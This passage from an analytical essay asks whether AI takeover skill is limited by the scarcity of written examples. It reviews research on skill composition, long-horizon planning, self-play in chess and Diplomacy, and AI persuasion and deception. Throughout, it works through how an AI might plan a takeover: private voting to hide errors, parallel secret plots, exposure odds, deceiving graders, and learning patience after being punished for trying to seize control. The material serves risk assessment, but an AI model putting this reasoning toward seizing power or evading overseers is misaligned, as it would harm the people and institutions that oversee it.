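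The proof covers most combinations of skills but not all, so it cannot guarantee competence at any particular one. It also assumes that skills mix at random within a type of text, whereas in real writing some skills rarely appear together. An article about bond markets, for example, seldom requires the reader to judge whether a sergeant will obey an order. The combinations that matter for taking power may be among these rare ones. The theory also implies that models master common skills sooner than rare ones.

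*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and forms of logical argument, and 100 fairly unusual topics. A model receives a random topic and *k* random skills, with a definition and an example of each skill, and must write about the topic using all the skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. Asked for a text on duelling that used self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics, GPT-4 wrote a duellist's boast. The duellist calls victory as certain as an object's fall, reasons that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and blames any defeat on uneven ground. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for each four-skill problem.

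Random choice makes it very hard to pass by repeating examples. From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of different sets of five is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ÷ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion.

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has fewer than two tokens for each set, before anyone specifies a topic.

GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of problems with two skills, 52% with four and 36% with five, counting the best of three attempts at each. Most other models' scores had already fallen sharply at three. On the strictest version, which dropped the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it, GPT-4 scored 12% with five. Yu and colleagues estimated from an open corpus that at most 7% of those combinations of five skills and a topic would appear anywhere in training text, so more than a third of GPT-4's successes must have been new combinations. The estimate assumes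 that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

Later work suggests that a model can learn how to combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) trained two small models on about 14,000 short texts, none of which used more than three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The models were then tested on combinations of other kinds of skills, such as logic and reasoning about what other people think. On sets of three, one model improved from 4% to 37% and the other from 8% to 49%. Training on single-skill texts alone got the first model only to 5%, so its gain came mostly from practice at combining. On sets of five, the first model still reached only 2% after the full training.

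*Skill-Mix* also supplied the material for *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which taught a 3-billion-parameter model two kinds of logical argument separately, each tied to a made-up word. When a prompt contained both words, the model used both kinds of argument in one text with high accuracy, although its training had never combined them.

These results answer the simplest form of the objection to decomposition, that a model can only combine what it has already seen combined. They are much weaker evidence about plans, because a metaphor and a syllogism can appear in the same text without affecting each other, and the texts are only four sentences long. *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, explicitly distinguishes applying two skills in turn from integrating them, and its combination problems can't be solved without integration.

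### When the steps depend on one another

Performance looked far worse on tasks in which each step uses the previous step's result. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell towards zero as the problems grew.

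More examples didn't fix this. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it was nearly perfect at sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones. Writing out every intermediate step in the training examples didn't help with the larger problems either. The model was more likely to be right when the partial calculations it needed had appeared often in its training data. For one problem size it hadn't practised, 82% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working, so it had presumably recognised the answer or guessed well.

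This is the best experimental support for the scarcity argument as it applies to combining skills. If models only put together sequences that resemble ones they have seen, a model could know everything about finance and recruitment and still make mistakes in a long plan with an unfamiliar structure.

Some of this weakness in combining skills persists. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters had to answer questions by linking several facts from a text. It found every fact it needed on 36 questions but still answered 32 of them wrong. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter and Jerzak (2026) found that models could read numbers almost perfectly from text, images or sound, but failed at multiplying them as the amount of arithmetic grew. Their accuracy was often close to zero on the largest problems.

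But models that reason in steps before answering have raised this limit considerably. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning problems. Each problem describes a starting position, a goal and the permitted actions. For example, if a truck in Paris must deliver a package to London, the model has to list the loading, driving and unloading in a valid order. A program then checks the plan. They also ran every problem with its names replaced by random strings, so that the models couldn't rely on the meanings of words like "truck" and "drive".

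| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best specialised planning program | 234 | 234 |

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure even when the names were scrambled, so familiarity may have helped it on those. On the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total with scrambled names than with the original ones.

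In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words one after another and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models that answered without reasoning were more likely to make a mistake when they could see their earlier mistakes. This was true of larger models too, but not of the reasoning models tested for it. When asked to do as many steps as possible in one go, large models that answered directly managed no more than about six, while GPT-5 managed 2,176.

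They also point out that small gains in reliability pay off disproportionately on long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently, and can't correct mistakes, then the length of task it completes half the time is

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*).

If steps succeed or fail independently, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of completing a 69-step plan. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step plan. The improvement would look negligible on a test of single steps. This counts against the weak version of the scarcity argument, because models might become able to finish long plans without much warning from short tests.

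Practice also helps models combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training improved the model's accuracy on puzzles larger than any it had practised. However, the model first produced a given solution pattern some time before it could do so reliably. That delay does no harm on a puzzle, because the model can try again.

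### Twenty steps, and what happens after a failure

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of them necessary, and each works 95% of the time. The chance that the whole plan works is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Now allow one retry at each step, with the same chance of success and independent of the first try. A step then fails only if both tries fail, with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, and the chance for the whole plan is

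0.9975²⁰ ≈ 95%.

One retry can turn a plan that usually fails into one that nearly always works. Much of ordinary business relies on retries, such as calling another supplier when one lets you down.

Taking power is different because other people are trying to stop it. A garrison commander who has turned down one approach may report it and will be warier of the next, so a second try is harder and may never happen. The table adds these effects, using invented numbers.

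| What happens when a step fails | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is over | 95% | 36% |
| One independent retry | 99.75% | 95% |
| Half the time, opponents notice and end the attempt; otherwise one retry | 97.4% | 59% |
| The same, but the retry works only half the time | 96.25% | 47% |

Most of the benefit of retrying disappears even though opponents miss half of the failures.

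An attempt to take power can sometimes survive detection. Lenin's party took power within four months of the failed armed protest of July 1917. A planner can also favour steps that look innocent when they fail, such as applying for a job. Defenders, too, have to succeed at several steps, because someone must notice the attempt, convince others and act in time. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole response works only 51% of the time.

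There is a way to make steps more reliable without trying them in the world first. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. That takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong one would have counted as failure. The system asks for each move separately and keeps collecting answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and has a single rival, it wins the vote with probability

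1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)*ᵏ*).

If *p* is 95% and an answer must lead by three votes, each step becomes 99.985% reliable, and a 20-step plan would succeed 99.7% of the time. Relatively small models without special training in reasoning were enough.

An AI could vote in private before each move of a real plan, so no opponent would see the rejected answers. But voting only removes errors that a model makes on one attempt and not on the next. Like the averaging that improved the chess models, it fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Voting also can't reduce uncertainty in the world itself. If there is a 5% chance that a colonel will change his mind on the night of a coup, that chance stays the same even if a thousand copies of the model agree about what he will do.

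### What remains once the parts are mastered

In nearly all of these experiments, someone else had already divided up the problem. Skill-Mix names and defines the skills. The planning problems list every possible action. Sinha and colleagues supply both the plan and the facts. Meyerson and colleagues start with the steps already defined and describe finding them automatically as an open question. A would-be ruler has to work out for himself whether the army, the banks or the party congress will decide the outcome, and skill at handling the other two won't make up for a wrong answer. The need for this judgment is the strongest remaining argument for a distinct takeover skill. Historians disagree about which factor mattered even when they know how events turned out.

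Secrecy adds another difficulty because it changes how every other part works. Management books recommend regular meetings, written records, open recruitment and reference checks, all of which would expose a conspiracy. Auditors make finance safer by letting more people see the accounts. Persuading more people brings in more help but also more potential informers. Each added activity in a plot makes the others riskier, whereas adding a metaphor to a Skill-Mix paragraph doesn't make the syllogism fail. Some relevant writing exists on secret projects, such as company mergers and the surprise attacks that military historians have described in detail. But these projects had legal protection or a state behind them, and most had to stay hidden for months rather than years.

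Judging timing and loyalty is part of ordinary work too. A firm that launches a product a year early can fail, and managers have to guess who will stay when things go badly. For these judgments, an AI would mostly lack recent, local facts about particular people, which more examples of successful coups wouldn't supply.

Some writers on takeover doubt that an AI would depend on one chain of steps. Humans need a simple strategy that everyone can follow. An AI with far more working memory might pursue a thousand plans at once, including separate plans for each country, and drop or change them as events required. This would help with timing and bad luck, but it would make secrecy harder. If an AI ran 100 plots, each with an independent 2% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one would be exposed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

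One objection is that an AI may not be able to produce the thousand plans easily. Language-model agents have been noticeably weak at planning over the medium term and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents capable of serious harm might therefore be unusually poor planners for their general ability, need a lot of effort to produce a good plan, and produce fewer of them.

The results on formal planning problems make this argument less convincing than it would have been in 2023, at least where the rules are known and nobody interferes. The argument holds up better when it concerns how much computation planning takes. Corrêa and colleagues report that language models used orders of magnitude more energy than planning programs that solve some of the same problems in seconds on one processor, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single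 problem.

If the suggestion is right, it supports the scarcity argument's conclusion more strongly than the written record does. An agent that was expert at the parts but poor at combining them would be likely to cause serious but survivable failures. But its weakness would be in planning generally, and developers have a strong commercial reason to fix that, because customers want AI that can finish long projects. Such an agent could also work for a person who plans well.

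## Can practice in training replace written examples?

Some chess programs play better than any human without ever having seen a human game. If an AI could learn to take power the same way, by practising against copies of itself, the premise that takeover skill can come only from written examples would be false. Whether this is possible depends on why practice works so well in chess, and on how much of that carries over to struggles in which people have to win allies.

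### How AlphaZero learned without human games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It started with the rules of each game and a neural network. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), of how the game will end. Because the network's parameters start as random numbers, these outputs are useless before training.

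AlphaZero then plays against itself. Before each move it explores 800 possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried. Looking ahead usually turns up better moves than the network would have picked on its own. When the game ends, the program records the result *z* as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

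(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln(*p*)

where *v* is the result the network predicted, *p* is the probability it gave each move, and *π* is how often the search chose that move. Reducing the squared term makes the network better at telling who is winning. Reducing the rest makes it suggest at once the moves that it previously found only by searching. The better network guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

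Practice replaced written examples when AlphaZero learned chess. It played 44 million games in nine hours, and after the first four it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that human experts had refined for years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also discovered for itself the 12 openings that people play most often.

Practice can sometimes teach a machine tacit knowledge that people have never managed to write down. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. Programs had to learn from records of games at first, and later from self-play.

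Three things made this possible. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so it could work out the consequences of any move without a real board. It could easily play millions of games. And every game had a clear result, because the programmers declared a draw when a game went on too long.

Chess has fixed rules, quick games and clear results, which let AlphaZero learn by playing against itself. A real struggle for power has none of these in full. Nobody can list every move open to a general, or calculate how a crowd will react to it. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, and if each attempt to take power lasted three months, that many attempts in a row would take 11 million years. The result is often clear in the end, but it may come years after the decisions that caused it. Until then, it can be hard to tell whether a minister who resigns has been beaten or is waiting to return. People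 who make the scarcity argument are right that nobody can train an AI to seize power in the way DeepMind trained AlphaZero.

### When winning requires allies

Chess also suits self-play because it has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses. If such a game is balanced, there is a strategy that will not lose on average against any opponent, and well-designed self-play moves towards it. The program therefore doesn't need to have played against humans. This guarantee disappears when players need one another's help.

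Researchers have studied the difference in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. The first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. An attack usually needs support from a second unit, often another player's. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and one player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

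Like chess, Diplomacy has exact rules, a clear result and games that are easy to repeat. If those features are enough, self-play should master it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) tested this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) with DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version, DORA scored 78% against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria, even though its opponents had been free to practise against it first.

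The researchers tested DORA against other programs, including SearchBot, a strong agent that had learned from human games. In the seven-player games, they put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. If a game ends without a winner, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

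| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on the run |
| An agent that began with human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| The same agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among agents that played somewhat like people, and even worse among agents trained by its own method from a different random start. This is probably because allies have to agree on details. When two armies attack a province together, one must advance while the other supports it, and their orders must match exactly. Either army can be the one to advance, as long as both players expect it. Each training run settled on its own habits, so an outsider's orders didn't match those of the other players.

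More practice would not have solved this problem, because DORA practised only against copies of itself. An AI that rehearsed a struggle for power in the same way might learn to make threats that its copies would understand but a human general would ignore.

DORA beat the players it met in the two-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained another program to beat DORA by practising against a fixed copy of it, and this program won about 90% of the time. Defenders who can run a copy of a dangerous AI would have a similar advantage, at least until the AI changes.

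### Practising with a model of people

Meta's researchers then gave self-play a model of how people play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human games. During self-play, each simulated player tried to maximise

expected score − *λ* × (distance from human play)

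where the distance measures how much the player's choice of moves differs from that of the imitation network. A high *λ* keeps a player close to human habits, and a low one lets it do whatever wins.

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. With *λ* at 0.1, a player that maximises this sum picks B 23% of the time. With *λ* at 0.01, it picks B more than 99.9% of the time. The new agent, Diplodocus, modelled the other players as a mixture of types, some much closer to human habits than others, and chose its own moves with a low *λ*, which favours winning over imitating people.

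Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

The full game also requires conversation. An agent that learned to talk only by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, so the next agent also had to learn from human language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero inferred other players' intentions from their messages, chose its moves, and wrote messages to further its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average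 and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

These agents needed human data to learn how people behave, not to learn strategy, so that need supports the scarcity argument less than it seems to. DORA could already plan a conquest but didn't know how the people around it would behave, and games between ordinary players supplied that knowledge. The real-world equivalent would be records of how people bargain, keep promises and respond to threats, which are plentiful even though successful takeovers are rare.

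A defender of the argument can reply that Meta's human data was plentiful and came from the same game the agents would play. Meta had more than 40,000 games from one website, while scholars have counted only about 490 coup attempts. To find out which side is right, researchers would have to train an agent's model of people on records of other negotiations, then see how well the agent played Diplomacy.

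### Was Cicero a good diplomat?

Cicero's results could have come from good moves, good conversation, or both. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the moves they intended to make, so the researchers could compare those intentions with the messages the players received and the moves they made. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player adopted a suggested move that was not already in their plan.

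By this measure, people persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Cicero broke promises to people in 0.76% of messages, and people broke promises to each other in 1.5%, though the researchers' software for detecting broken promises was wrong about half the time it flagged one. People still suspected lies from Cicero about twice as often as from humans. The researchers had told them that a computer was playing, which may have made them more suspicious.

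Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the people. It also usually held more centres than people did when playing the same country, which is better evidence of its strength. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 centres, compared with 1.0 for people.

In another 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another and varied the messages they could send. Some could write normally, some could send only the parts of messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 centres, too little to distinguish from chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Copies of Cicero may need to talk to one another less than people do, so this doesn't show that talk is useless among humans.

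Cicero was better at strategy than at persuasion because its makers could train strategy through practice in a game with exact rules, whereas for conversation they relied heavily on imitating human messages. The scarcity argument would suggest the opposite order, with persuasion learned before strategy. The order in which an AI acquires abilities depends partly on what its developers can have it practise, however much people have written about each subject. But Cicero is an old and specialised system, and its strategy worked on a map with 75 locations.

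### Learning to plan from many unrelated tasks

Developers might not have to simulate a struggle for power if practice at other tasks teaches planning in general. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how this could happen at a hypothetical company that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. After that, it practises a wide variety of tasks by reinforcement learning, such as solving mathematical puzzles, playing strategy games, writing software and giving business advice.

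Cotra argues that models learn general principles when easier methods fall short. A model that only has to predict wedding announcements from one newspaper can memorise their phrases, and one that only has to be fairly good at many kinds of text can rely on crude statistics. But if a model must be very accurate on many kinds of text, memorising everything takes too much room and crude statistics aren't good enough, so training pushes it towards principles that apply everywhere, such as how causes work and what people want. She expects varied, difficult tasks in reinforcement learning to have the same effect. By contrast, programs that practised a single video game arguably memorised many sequences of moves.

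She adds that a company that wanted new science would have a commercial reason to choose tasks that require long-range planning and unexpected solutions, because it would not be satisfied with a model that could only repeat familiar methods. Alex could then plan a takeover without having practised one. But Cotra explicitly assumes, without defending this in the essay, that this kind of training can be extended far enough to produce such a model. She explains why general planning skill might emerge but leaves open how much practice that would take.

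Training on varied tasks might favour general habits because they can earn rewards more often. Suppose a model makes a million attempts, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most 1,000 times, while a habit that helps with every kind can earn one up to a million times. Checking a plan for weak points before acting might be such a habit.

Working out what the grader wants is another skill that helps across varied tasks. Cotra expects Alex to learn this too, because human raters make systematic mistakes and would sometimes reward deceit more highly than honesty. If graders are easy to fool, a model trained on varied tasks may learn to manipulate them sooner than it learns to plan. Which skill it learned would depend on how the company scored the tasks.

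### How much do current models owe to practice?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that practice contributes much to today's models. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he described them as "primarily powered by imitative learning". In his view, companies add a little reinforcement learning to what models learn by predicting human text.

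Byrnes's main reason is that reinforcement learning gives a model much less information than predicting text does. When a model predicts a 10,000-token document, it gets a correction at every token. When it writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and is graded only on its answer, it gets a single yes or no. Reinforcement learning could therefore change the model much less, even with the same amount of computing power.

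He also cites research suggesting that models trained in this way rarely find answers that the original model would not find in 1,000 tries. That means the training adds about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ is 1,024), whereas he says pretraining adds hundreds or thousands. He warns that these studies were done outside the leading companies and may miss their best methods.

Ten bits may still matter a great deal for taking power. If a computer can check the answers, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries is nearly as useful as one that succeeds on the first, because it can keep trying. A plotter usually can't keep trying, so training that turned a one-in-a-thousand plan into the first plan a model proposed could make the difference between almost certain failure and a real chance, even though it would add little new knowledge.

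Byrnes thinks models struggle more the further they get from their training data. They can fit many ideas into the text they are working on, but he doubts that, without changes to their weights, they can keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas for months, as people do. The mathematical results of late 2026 show that models can get further from existing solutions than this might suggest. Those results are weaker evidence about whether models can learn on the job for months, which is closer to what a conspirator or a new ruler would have to do.

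His 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* uses building a company as a practical test. People can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, but he expected that language models would never do this without human intervention. In the interview, he added that companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and practice tasks, which focus heavily on programming and do not target the abilities needed to take over the world. He therefore considers good programming weak evidence of those abilities.

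This is some of the best support for the scarcity argument, but it doesn't reassure Byrnes. He puts the chance of catastrophe at about 90%, because he expects a different kind of AI that learns mainly from practice and planning, as he thinks the human brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that it might take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive version of such an AI to superintelligence. AI would then gain takeover skill late but very suddenly. The years in which language models lacked that skill would give people little practice at dealing with the new kind of AI.

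### Work that takes years to score

Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it should work best on tasks whose results can be checked. AI could therefore become excellent at mathematics and programming while its political judgment improves slowly.

Practice on checkable tasks may still teach habits that are useful elsewhere. In the interview with Liron Shapira, Byrnes described a model that tries many approaches to a mathematical problem and learns from those that reach the right answer. Such a model learns to notice when it is on the wrong track and change course, and to try one strategy after another. Planning requires both habits, though someone plotting to seize power often can't try a second strategy after the first has failed.

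Shapira pointed to charts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which suggested in early 2026 that models could complete tasks lasting several hours, perhaps fourteen. He cautioned against taking the higher figure literally because the test was becoming too easy, but he saw no sign of a slowdown. Byrnes thought models were much better at imitating what people do over minutes or hours than over weeks or months. Preparing to take power usually takes months at least, so success on day-long tasks is little evidence that a model could do it.

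A task can be hard to check because people disagree about what counts as success or because the result takes a long time to arrive. Experts may never agree on whether a research proposal was good, but an election has an official result, and a company's takeover bid succeeds or fails. Many contests for power are similarly slow to finish but easy to score afterward. Training on them would be slow, but a company running many such projects at once would collect results faster than any one politician could.

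Companies can avoid waiting for results by having people rate plans in advance, but this changes what the model practises. Cotra describes a model that gives business advice and is rewarded partly for how promising its ideas sound and partly for how well they work. Since results may take a year, a company in a hurry would rely on the ratings, and its model would get far more practice at sounding convincing than at being right. This is a better reason than the shortage of written examples to expect models to learn persuasion before planning.

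### Must an unrehearsed plan fail?

Nobody can practise taking over the world and then start again. *Contra EY*, a 2022 essay, raises this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky's takeover scenarios, in which an AI designs unfamiliar technology and gets people to build it. According to the essay, Yudkowsky assumes the AI would succeed without the long trial and error that human inventors need.

The essay compares Lockheed, which designed and built a new jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, with the Wright brothers, who needed four years to build a working aeroplane. It took another 23 years before anyone mass-produced one. Lockheed could draw on some forty years of experience with aircraft that the Wrights did not have. The essay argues that an AI that wanted to replace human workers with its own machines would be in the Wright brothers' position, and would have to depend on human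 workers for decades, however quickly it could think.

This objection is strongest against plans that require new inventions. Defenders of the scenarios reply that an AI needs only one design that works, and could choose one whose behaviour it can predict. Engineers, for example, can get water to a tap without predicting every swirl in the pipe. Critics respond that people found such reliable designs through experiments. Neither reply includes an estimate of how many experiments an AI could skip.

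The objection is much weaker against plans that use existing tools and institutions. *Contra EY* concedes that people can already cause some catastrophes without new technology, though it expects AI to increase those risks only somewhat. Coup plotters can't rehearse the real event either, yet about half of recorded attempts succeed. Even complicated engineering can work the first time if people have tested enough of its parts. Apollo 8, which the essay cites as an example of a fast project, carried astronauts around the Moon and back on the first attempt.

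Rehearsing the parts of a plan separately helps a lot, but it doesn't show how they interact. Suppose a plan has ten parts that succeed or fail independently, each with an 80% chance of success. The whole plan then works 11% of the time. If rehearsal raises each part to 99%, the plan works 90% of the time. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the parts interfere with one another and make the plan fail, in a way that separate rehearsals wouldn't reveal. The plan then works 45% of the time, which is far better than 11% but still poor odds for an AI that could wait.

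Simulation could reveal some of these interactions, but DORA had a perfect simulation of the rules and still modeled the other players poorly. Language models can at least imitate the people in a simulated negotiation, much as the imitation network did for Diplodocus. Their imitations would be least reliable in situations that people have seldom written about, such as an army receiving orders from a machine.

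Ordinary work lets an AI practise some of the skills a takeover would need on real people. An AI that runs a purchasing department negotiates with suppliers, learns which promises they keep, and deals with colleagues who want different things. Its employer pays for this practice and corrects its mistakes. Nobody would take a badly handled negotiation as an early sign that the AI was developing takeover skills, because human managers often make the same mistakes.

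Obvious attempts to seize control might attract more attention, but punishing them in training could backfire. Cotra expects that if a company caught Alex, the hypothetical AI in her scenario, trying to seize control, it would give Alex a large negative reward. She thinks this would probably teach Alex to be more patient, which would make the next warning sign harder to see.

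## Do today's models deceive better than they plan and compete for power?

The fourth step of the scarcity argument is that models become skilled at deception before they become skilled at takeover. If so, current models should be good at deceiving and noticeably worse at planning and competing for power. These skills are hard to compare directly because researchers measure deception by changed opinions and strategy by games won, but skilled people provide a rough standard for both. If models beat expert persuaders but lose to competent strategists, the predicted gap exists.

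### Changing minds in one conversation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared commercial AI systems with some of the best human arguers they could recruit. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

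The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, ordinary members of the public by 4.7 and the AI systems by about 13. The researchers estimated the persuasiveness of 275 people individually, and none matched the AI systems' average.

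Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, with replies of about 55 words after a minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once.

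An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed opinions more. Accuracy mattered less, and participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false. So the AI's whole lead over champions came from writing faster, which let it make more claims. A large supply of written arguments might explain why a model argues as well as a champion, but it doesn't explain why the model writes faster.

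In another experiment, an AI was also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants chatted with the AI or with one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21 pence.

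However, the persuasion had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If the AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each month for ten months, it halved about every three and a half months. An effect that fades at that rate would last long enough to influence a vote a week later, but someone plotting to seize power needs allies who stay loyal for much longer, and would have to keep talking to them.

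### Eight weeks of covert argument

Some sceptics doubt that a chatbot could make many small influences add up over months without anyone noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

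Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, and it had to argue without seeming to have an agenda. Either constraint could explain the small effect, so the result doesn't show that the model lacked skill at slow influence. The researchers also gave it a fixed instruction instead of letting it devise its own approach. Still, the most direct evidence available on gradual, hidden influence shows a very small effect.

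Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that results outside experiments are equally modest. If every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, he reasons, its effects should be visible by now, but he finds no evidence of them. This is puzzling because *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that seven leading models changed opinions more than standard campaign advertisements did.

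Tadepalli's observation has a weakness, since a covert campaign that worked well would leave little evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues give two reasons to take it seriously. Most people won't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger unless someone pays them, and how many people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is.

### Is persuasion the same as deception?

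It is possible to change someone's mind without deceiving them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to win people over with information. Some of it was false, but the experiment was not designed to measure lying.

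*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Each model therefore served as its own baseline, because it argued for the truth with some participants and against it with others.

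Lying did not consistently put the models at a disadvantage. The models substantially raised belief in conspiracies when told to promote them and substantially lowered it when told to debunk them. Participants rated the promoting model as more informative and trusted AI more after talking to it. Telling the truth did have some advantages. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of the lies. Debunking also strongly influenced the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting a conspiracy had little influence on them.

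These results are good evidence that models can already deceive ordinary people in conversation, as the scarcity argument predicts. They don't establish *D*, the date when models can reliably mislead their overseers. Overseers can run checks that a participant in a short chat cannot, and they routinely make corrections like the one that undid the lies in this experiment.

### Language models in simulated crises

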